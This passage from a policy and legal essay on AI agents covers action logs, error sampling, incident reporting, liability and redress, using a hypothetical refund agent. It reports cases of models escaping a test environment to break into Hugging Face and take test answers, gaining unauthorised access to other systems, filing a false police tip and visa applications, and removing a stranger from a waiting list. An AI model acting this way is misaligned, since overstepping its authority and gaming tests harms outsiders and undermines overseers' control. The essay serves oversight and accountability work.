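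Suppose version C refuses a customer a refund for a coat because, as in the earlier example, it searched for orders under a new email address, and the customer complains. If the log contained only "refused, no matching order", the refusal would look correct to a reviewer, who couldn't see the search that caused it. The table lists what the log would need to contain for someone to reconstruct the decision.

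| Entry | In the coat case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number, and the time and order of each step | The search came before the policy check | Nobody can tell which step caused the refusal |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | The returns policy in use that day | The reviewer may judge the decision by a later policy |
| Authority in force and who granted it | Refusals allowed; refunds capped at €100 | An unauthorised action looks like an ordinary one |
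| What the agent received | The customer's message and the search result | A wrong input looks like bad reasoning |
| Exact action and inputs | A search under the new email address | The error is invisible |
| Result of each check or approval | No approval required | The retailer can't tell whether its controls worked |
| What actually changed | Refusal sent; no payment made | The log may record a payment that failed |
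| Later corrections | The employee found the order and paid | The same error can't inform the next test |

The agent's own explanation can also go in the log, but it is weak evidence, because the model generates it like any other text and it may not describe what led to the decision. The surrounding software should record the tool calls where the agent can't edit them. If the payment service belongs to another company, both companies need to use the same case number, or a reviewer won't be able to match the request to the transfer.

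Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, so a credit agent's log could omit some of the entries above and still be lawful. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

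Six months may also be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. If the company had deleted its records after six months, it could not have investigated. But version C's logs would contain customers' messages and purchase histories, and the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. The retailer could keep the full entries for a year and restrict who may open them, or delete the messages earlier and keep the tool calls.

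### How many cases to check

Version C's logs would contain about 80,000 actions a month, too many for employees to read. Instead, they can check a random sample of cases. If a share p of the decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 299 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error. So if employees check that many and find none, the retailer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. That still allows for nearly 100 wrong decisions a month. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer would have to check 2,995 cases and find no errors.

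The calculation assumes that employees recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60%, the chance of finding at least one error in 299 cases falls to about 83%, and they need to check 498 cases to get back to 95%. At ten minutes per case with the full log open, checking 299 cases takes about 50 hours a month.

A random sample also provides little information about small groups. If 2,000 of the 10,000 requests end in refusal, a sample of 299 will contain only about 60 refusals. If 200 requests come from customers who write in Polish, the sample will contain about six of those requests. The retailer should therefore sample refusals separately, along with payments just under the cap and any group for whom it has reason to expect problems.

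Sampling is unlikely to find rare, serious events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, and Anthropic came across them only later, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

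Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. A random sample of 299 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of the four. At two minutes each, people would have needed more than 300,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts, which explains why Anthropic used a model. But a model may overlook behaviour that it is prone to itself, so someone should also check part of its work by hand.

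For version C, the retailer can both sample ordinary decisions to estimate how often they are wrong and have software flag every event that should never happen, such as a second payment for the same order.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. According to OpenAI (2026), the models (GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype) got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to take the answers to the test from its production database. They also used four accounts on four other services.

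*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the first action investigators recovered dates from 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. They later corrected their initial account of the intrusion's length, which matters because the dates determine which records to search and which data may have been exposed.

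Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agent it was. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to the security company Rescana, OpenAI found supporting evidence in its own logs on 18 and 19 July and first had direct contact with Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI publicly identified itself the next day.

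The date when OpenAI first noticed the activity is disputed. OpenAI says its security team discovered it internally but gives no date. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI did not connect its agent to the attack until several days later. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. According to Rescana's dates, the victim had stopped the agent at least five days before OpenAI found the evidence that its agent was responsible.

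OpenAI's technical report in August traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued the task in ways their developers did not intend) as of security. It has notified the owners of the other affected services, deactivated the prototype, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently.

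### The false police tip and the visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on servers through basic software flaws, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than its earlier security incidents and found "minimal real-world impact".

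Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an imaginary witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions permits everything else. If Anthropic had instead listed what the model could do and blocked the rest, it would have had to decide about forms in advance.

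Anthropic found Claude's false homicide tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the department, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police nevertheless called the delay "unacceptable".

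An Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them. Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

| Event | When it happened | When the company responsible found it | When the affected organisation knew |
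|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 18 to 19 July, on Rescana's dates | By 13 July, through its own monitoring |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October |
| Fourth Anthropic security case | January | August | By 9 September |

Only Hugging Face found the problem on its own. It runs a technology platform and has a security team, while the police had a web form and a spam filter. A small shop that received a false order from someone else's agent probably couldn't tell that an agent had sent it.

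Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Other testers face the same problem. KRDO reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a set of 122 cybersecurity challenges. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. A retailer that tests version C should therefore block real payments and outgoing email at the network level, because telling the agent that it is in a simulation provides no protection.

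### Existing duties to report incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers will generally have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The duty starts in December 2027 for credit and hiring systems.

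Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, a provider sends its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The intrusion at Hugging Face probably counts as such a breach. OpenAI could object that the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, but this argument applies better to the internal prototype than to GPT-5.6 Sol. The false police tip caused none of the listed harms.

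California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law covers incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the law would apply only if the escape counted as deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's similar law has a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

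The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This is the only one of these duties that clearly applies to version C. If the agent emails a customer's file to a stranger, the retailer may have to report it, and must also tell the customer if the risk to them is high. If the agent wrongly refuses 500 refunds, the retailer has nothing to report because no personal data has leaked.

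After Anthropic's October report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force made a broader demand that AI companies report and immediately correct rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Companies must also notify the parties affected, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). The task force calls this mandatory, but Aydogan reports that its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later, the government had not yet built the reporting system, and the task force's first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

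The table applies each duty as if it had been in force at the time.

| Duty | Who must report | Hugging Face intrusion | False police tip | 500 wrongful refund refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | No; not a high-risk system | No | No; refunds aren't high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Probably | No | No |
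| California frontier law | Developer of a frontier model | Doubtful | No | No |
| GDPR | Controller of the data | Only if it put personal data at risk | No | No |
| White House demand | AI companies | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Public databases record some events that these duties miss. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classifies events from news coverage. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists Anthropic's security cases as an incident because the AI systems directly caused unauthorised access. The monitor doesn't require proof of serious harm, but it can include only events that are already public, and AI writes at least part of its entries.

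A lower legal threshold would cover more events but could also give regulators more reports than they can handle. With 200 wrong decisions a month, version C alone would generate 2,400 reports a year, most of them about small sums. Requiring reports only when an agent exceeds its authority and affects an outsider would produce far fewer, and would have covered both the intrusion and the false tip.

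The main problem in the Philadelphia case was that Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip. It told the police nine days later, so it would have met a 15-day deadline that started when it became aware. The AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but it sets no maximum time for noticing an incident. The retailer can set a limit for version C, for instance by having someone check every flagged payment within a working day.

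The retailer also depends on its vendor for warnings. If version C starts paying refunds twice at another shop, none of these duties requires the vendor to tell the retailer. The retailer would have to put that requirement in the contract, with a deadline that runs from when the vendor first sees the fault rather than from when it finds the cause.

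## Assigning liability and giving redress

Customers already harmed by a fault need compensation, which a warning from the vendor doesn't provide. To get it, they need someone to claim against, a legal ground and enough evidence. So far, courts have dealt with such claims mainly for chatbots, whose users read a statement and then act on it themselves.

### What courts decided about chatbots

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied within a week, but the airline refused the application.

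In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

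Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, gave misleading information because it didn't take reasonable care, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on that information. The main evidence was a screenshot, and Moffatt didn't have to explain how the chatbot worked. The airline never showed why customers should trust one part of its website over another. It produced neither the contract terms it cited nor any evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, so it accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight.

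The decision doesn't bind other courts, but *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar German ruling from June 2026. The court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

Both cases concern statements. Moffatt won by showing that the chatbot's answer led him to buy the flights. If version C wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer hasn't relied on anything, so the same claim wouldn't apply. The customer has to enforce the right to the refund instead.

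### Contracts that software makes

An agent can also commit its user to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law approved in 1999 and since adopted by forty-nine states, covers such contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds independently, without review by an individual. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Under the official comments, the program is a tool and the person who uses it is responsible for the results.

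In 2024, the UN's commission on trade law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which applies the same idea to systems that use AI. Under the Model Law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under these rules, a contract can exist, but a court may still have to decide whether to enforce a bargain that nobody intended. Suppose version C offers a customer €4,000 for returning a €40 shirt. In many countries, a customer who knows that an offer is a mistake can't enforce it. Similarly, under the Model Law's rule on unexpected actions, the customer can't rely on the offer if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew or should have known that. An offer of €55 is harder to judge, because a customer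 could reasonably take the extra €15 for goodwill.

The American Act also protects individuals from some of their own errors. If someone types 100 instead of 10 and the other side's program gives no chance to correct it, they can usually undo the transaction by promptly reporting the error and returning what they received. The rule doesn't help a customer whose own agent misunderstood an instruction, as when the personal agent in the earlier example accepted store credit instead of cash.

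EU law is less settled. Consumers must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, and CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (July 2026), by the law professor Christoph Busch, finds it unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. Busch also finds that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader when an agent buys the wrong product or authorises a payment it shouldn't have. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Whether a company can enforce such a position depends on each country's payment law.

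### Comparing an agent with an employee

In the UK, liability is simpler between the retailer and its customers. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does. This holds even if another company designed or supplies the agent, so the retailer can't send a refused customer to the vendor.

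One of the guidance's examples is an agent that processes refunds. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the type of request and any differences in time limits or amounts. If the agent sometimes ignores an extended returns policy, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflow. The guidance explains existing law and adds no duties, but a business that breaks that law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate consumers.

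The comparison with employees works well in consumer law because the retailer owes the refund, whoever handles the request. It works less well elsewhere. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But this liability depends on a wrong by the employee, who owes other people a duty of care. Software owes no duties, so strictly speaking it commits no wrong for which the retailer could be liable. A court would have to find that the retailer itself was careless, or treat the agent's conduct as the retailer's own.

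Software also has no assets, so nobody can collect money from version C, whereas a human agent who claims authority they don't have can be personally liable to the person they misled. Many laws on fraud and computer crime also require intent. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that nobody would have to answer for acts that would be criminal if a person committed them.

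In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt draws on the law and economics of people who act for others to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. An agent may know things its principal doesn't, has discretion over how to do the job, and may not be loyal. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions people can't interpret, so new legal and technical infrastructure is needed. For instance, the threat of dismissal makes an employee careful about refunds but has no comparable effect on version C.

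*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) considers whether developers and deployers should be liable under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for outcomes they couldn't fully anticipate. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Herbosch favours targeted refinements over an overhaul. I think this is closer to right for refunds, because the retailer already owes the money under ordinary law.

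The policy organisation interface suggests the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a different model. As interface describes it, the Act moves liability from the human occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. By analogy, the vendor would bear more of the liability when the retailer's employee only observes version C than when the employee approves its payments. But regulators can assess a vehicle's autonomy before it goes on the road, while the retailer can change version C's approval threshold at any time. A similar rule for agents would have to account for who chose the settings.

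### Negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what was reasonable, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant intended the harm.

What counts as reasonable care for an agent is still uncertain. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to consider how carefully a company selected its vendor. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that American courts probably won't make AI developers liable without fault, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms are emerging. Voluntary guidance could help them. If version C paid a refund because of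 hidden instructions in an email, a claimant could point out that OWASP lists this attack first and that the retailer never tested for it.

California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Anita Srinivasan (2026) points out in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the law doesn't settle how to divide liability when agents from several developers combine without direct human authorisation. Legislators could make each developer liable for the whole loss, split liability according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

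The kind of loss also matters, because English and German courts rarely allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, though French law is more open to them. Moffatt's loss was purely financial too, but the tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care because of its commercial relationship with its customer. The retailer's customers have no such relationship with the vendor or the model company.

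### The new EU product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage that defective products cause to individuals and extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's summary. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to ActuIA, a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and can't use a contract term to avoid liability to the victim.

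The directive covers injury (including psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data not used for work. It doesn't cover lost money. Under the directive, a customer might have a claim against the vendor if version C deleted their family photographs while processing an attachment, but not if it wrongly withheld €4,000. The retailer couldn't use the directive against the vendor either, because only natural persons can claim, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows.

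The directive makes proof easier for the losses it does cover. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The vendor's action logs would be obvious evidence to request.

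Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Under a correction to its text, the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December, so older products stay under the previous rules. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve states had draft laws and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government still had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

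Software also changes after its release. According to Januschewsky, a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates, as long as it controls the software.

### Eighty wrongful refusals

Suppose 80 customers each order several items, receive them in separate parcels and then change their minds. EU law gives them 14 days from the day the last item arrives to withdraw from the order. All 80 ask in time, but version C refuses them because of three faults. The vendor's order tool gives the agent only the first parcel's delivery date. The order notes mention a second parcel, but the model ignores them. The retailer has also switched off a setting that sends orders with several parcels to an employee.

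At the average of €40 assumed earlier, the retailer owes the customers €3,200. The table shows who could claim against whom.

| Claimant | Defendant | Ground | Evidence needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Retailer | Right to withdraw from the purchase | Order, arrival date of the last parcel, withdrawal message | Realising that the refusal is wrong |
| Customer | Vendor or model company | Negligence | Duty of care, careless design, causal link | Financial loss alone rarely qualifies |
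| Customer | Vendor or model company | Product liability | Defect, damage, causal link | Lost money is excluded |
| Regulator or consumer group | Retailer | Consumer law | A pattern of wrongful refusals | Most of the records belong to the retailer |
| Retailer | Vendor | Contract | Log of the date the tool supplied, and what the contract promised | Limits on liability; the retailer's own setting |
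| Vendor | Model company | Contract | Repeated tests with the same inputs | Disclaimers in the model company's terms |

A customer's claim against the retailer is the easiest to prove, because the customer needs a few ordinary documents and doesn't have to know that an agent made the decision. The companies have the difficult job of tracing the fault.

If the retailer tries to recover its costs from the vendor, the log will show that the tool supplied the wrong date. The vendor will reply that an employee would have noticed the second parcel if the retailer had left the setting on. At the 60% catch rate assumed earlier, employees would have corrected about 48 of the 80 refusals, though nobody can tell which ones. A court that asks only what was more likely than not might therefore treat turning the setting off as a cause of all 80 refusals, or of none if the catch rate were 40%. Because the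 faulty tool also contributed to every refusal, the court would probably have to divide the loss between the two companies.

The vendor would find it even harder to recover its losses from the model company. The vendor could rerun the 80 cases with the correct date to show that the tool's error mattered, then with the original date and a different model. If the second model noticed the extra parcel in 70 cases, that would show that a better result was possible, but not that the first model fell short of anything its maker had promised. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers of the most advanced models use contracts to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller companies. If the vendor accepted such terms, it probably couldn't recover anything.

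The amount at stake between the companies is also too small for most companies to go to court over. The retailer owed the €3,200 anyway, so its loss is mostly the cost of correcting the mistakes. Reviewing 80 cases for 15 minutes each takes 20 hours, which costs €600 at €30 an hour.

Wrongful refusals can benefit the retailer. If one in ten of the refused customers complains, the retailer repays those eight a total of €320 and keeps €2,880 that belongs to the other 72. An agent that overpays costs its deployer money straight away, which gives the deployer a reason to find the fault. When an agent wrongly refuses customers, the pressure to find the fault has to come from customers, regulators or consumer groups. EU law lets approved consumer organisations seek compensation for many people in one action, but the organisation would first have to discover that the 80 refusals had a common cause.

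### How much model developers should bear

In this example the model company pays nothing, although its model ignored a note that a careful employee would have read. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers. The lack of developer liability does little harm to the refund customers, who can claim from the retailer. It matters more when an agent harms a stranger, or when the company that used the agent can't pay.

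The Trump administration wants to rely on liability instead of new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective. But there are few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be, and some legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) supports using liability but argues that the law has to change first.

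American legislators have proposed conflicting liability rules. The table's sources are a Senate Judiciary Committee summary for the AI LEAD Act, Stanciuc for the next two proposals, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) for the Illinois bill.

| Proposal | Effect on developers |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable under product liability law, for example for a defective design or a failure to warn |
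| Bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy | Liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills |
| Draft from Representative Trahan | Liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protected from some claims over mass harm if they did not act intentionally or recklessly and published safety and transparency reports |

The Illinois bill would reduce developers' liability for disasters, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A small deployer is least able to pay for harms this large.

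The main argument for liability without fault is that victims can't show a developer was careless, because design, training and safety choices are hidden inside a few companies. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument and also compares advanced AI to blasting and storing explosives, for which the law already imposes liability regardless of care. That comparison fits a model that helps someone build a weapon much better than one that misreads a delivery note.

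An analysis in Lawfare agrees that developers are often the only ones able to find and fix defects, but argues that users who know the risks should share responsibility, such as a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and uses it anyway. The retailer is in a similar position if it switched off the employee check after the vendor told it that version C is less reliable on orders split across several parcels.

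Ramakrishnan's more basic objection, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to do so. Relying on liability alone would therefore be "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. Anthropic, for example, found the false police tip in its own logs and disclosed it. A company that expected every such discovery to bring a lawsuit would have a reason to search less thoroughly, unless a law required the search.

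If developers were liable without fault, a claimant would no longer have to prove that the model company was careless, but would still have to show that the model, and not just the vendor's tool or the retailer's setting, caused the harm. That would remain difficult in the case of the 80 refusals. It would be much easier for Hugging Face, because OpenAI both developed the models that broke in and ran the test they escaped from. Liability without fault would therefore help most where the developer controlled the whole system and the victim had no contract with it.

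European lawmakers are having a similar argument. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and describes renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament is split over bringing such rules back.

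### Notice, explanation, review and reversal

Compensation is only one part of redress. The 80 customers also need to learn that something went wrong, find out why, have a person review their case and get the decision reversed.

Most of them won't discover the fault on their own, since the refusal email cites a real rule and a plausible date. Once eight customers have complained, the retailer could search its logs for every refused order with several parcels and find the other 72. The refund example in the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance advises businesses to correct the agent quickly, but it doesn't mention finding customers the agent has already refused. A retailer could fix the tool that afternoon and still keep the €2,880 until a regulator or a customer asked for it.

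An explanation is useful if it lets the customer spot the error. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company might provide one by showing how different data would have changed the result. In the refund case, the company could say that the agent used 3 March as the delivery date and would have paid if it had used 12 March. But this right is tied to the GDPR's rules on significant automated decisions, and the refusal of a €40 refund probably isn't significant enough. The customer can still request a copy of their personal data, which may include the delivery date.

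Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions involving high-risk systems, such as those used for credit. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a system's output, and this wording fits version B better than version C. A court would probably still treat a credit agent's refusal as the deployer's decision, because otherwise companies could avoid having to explain decisions by removing people from the process. The article doesn't cover refund decisions, because the systems that make them aren't classed as high-risk.

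Human review of an agent's decision works only if the reviewer has more information than the agent had. Suppose an agent refuses a claim for a missing second parcel because the case file lists the first parcel's delivery date under "delivered". An employee who sees only that file will confirm the refusal. The reviewer needs the courier's records for both parcels and the authority to pay.

Reversing a decision can also take more than a payment. Suppose the retailer's fraud-checking agent raised the customer's risk score because of the refused claim. If the retailer pays the €40 but doesn't correct the score, the customer may have trouble with the next return. If the delay also led the customer's bank to charge a €35 overdraft fee, the customer would need to claim that separately and show that the late refund caused it.

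### People without a contract

The 80 refusals could also affect someone who never dealt with the retailer. Suppose another company runs the warehouse that handles returned goods. A manager there sees that 80 fewer parcels are coming and cancels a temporary worker's shift, which would have paid €100. The worker's contract is with a staffing agency and doesn't guarantee any hours.

| Part of redress | Refused customer | Temporary worker |
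|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receives a refusal | Learns only that the shift is cancelled |
| Explanation | Can ask the retailer, with a legal right in significant cases | None about the refunds |
| Review by a person | Depends on the retailer, with a legal right in significant cases | None |
| Reversal | The retailer can still pay | The day has passed |
| Compensation | The refund, and sometimes further losses | Probably none |

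The worker has no contract claim, and in many countries no negligence claim for purely financial loss. Product liability doesn't cover lost wages without an injury, and consumer law doesn't apply because the worker bought nothing. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't help either, as in the earlier example of cancelled warehouse shifts. The worker is also unlikely to discover that a refund agent contributed to the cancelled shift.

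The worker would be in the same legal position if a human clerk had made the 80 mistakes. Courts limit claims for financial loss partly because one error can affect an unlimited number of people. A special right for people harmed by agents would therefore need a reason why agents are different, such as evidence that their errors spread further or are harder to trace.

The Australian gym booking shows a gap that is more specific to agents. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, and that customer had no contract with the assistant's user or developer. A person who deliberately tampered with the booking system might have broken the law, but the user hadn't approved the method and the developer knew nothing about the class. The other customer could complain to the gym, but to claim from the user or the developer, the customer would have to prove carelessness and a loss that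 a court would compensate. A missed gym class is unlikely to qualify.

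## What a framework for system-made decisions would need to contain

To help the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list, a law would have to name someone responsible for an agent's actions even if nobody chose its method. The problems in the refund case call for nine more provisions. For each one, the table gives a test that an auditor could run on a live or simulated system. "Required" means a law somewhere imposes the duty, "advised" means only voluntary guidance recommends it, and "absent" means neither does.

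### Ten provisions and their tests

| Provision | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the rules depend on what a system can do as well as on its declared use. | Give an agent a payment tool and leave its description unchanged. Its legal duties should change. | Required in UK financial services; advised elsewhere |
| Reserved decisions: some decisions take effect only if a person makes or approves them. | Tell the agent to carry out a reserved decision alone. Software outside the model should block it. | Required for some significant decisions under the GDPR; advised for irreversible actions |
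| Accountable party: a named person or company answers for each agent, and for any combination of agents. | Pick an action that involved two companies' agents. An outsider should be able to learn within a day who answers for it. | Required for single agents, for example in UK consumer law; absent for combinations |
| Limits on authority: software caps the agent's actions one by one and in total. | With valid credentials, attempt one payment above the cap and many just below it. The software should stop both attempts. | Required for algorithmic trading in the EU; advised elsewhere |
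| Oversight: the more an error could cost, the more closely people check. | Plant known errors among the cases that reviewers see. They should catch a share set in advance. | Required for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, without a target; advised elsewhere |
| Evidence: the deployer has test results from before release and after every important change. | Ask for results from whole tasks, run with today's model, tools and limits. | Required for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, but not after every change; advised elsewhere |
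| Records: a log shows what the agent did and on whose authority. | Give the log to someone new to the case. They should be able to find the step that settled the outcome. | Required for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, with few rules on content; advised elsewhere |
| Incident reports: the company responsible tells the authorities and the people affected. | Have the agent make a harmless unauthorised change to an outsider's test account. Time how long the company takes to notice and report it. | Required for some serious incidents and data breaches; a deadline for noticing is absent |
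| Redress: people can get a wrong decision explained, reviewed and corrected, even if someone else found the fault. | Plant one fault that affects ten test customers and complain for one of them. All ten should get a correction. | Required for significant automated decisions in the EU; a duty to find the other nine is absent |
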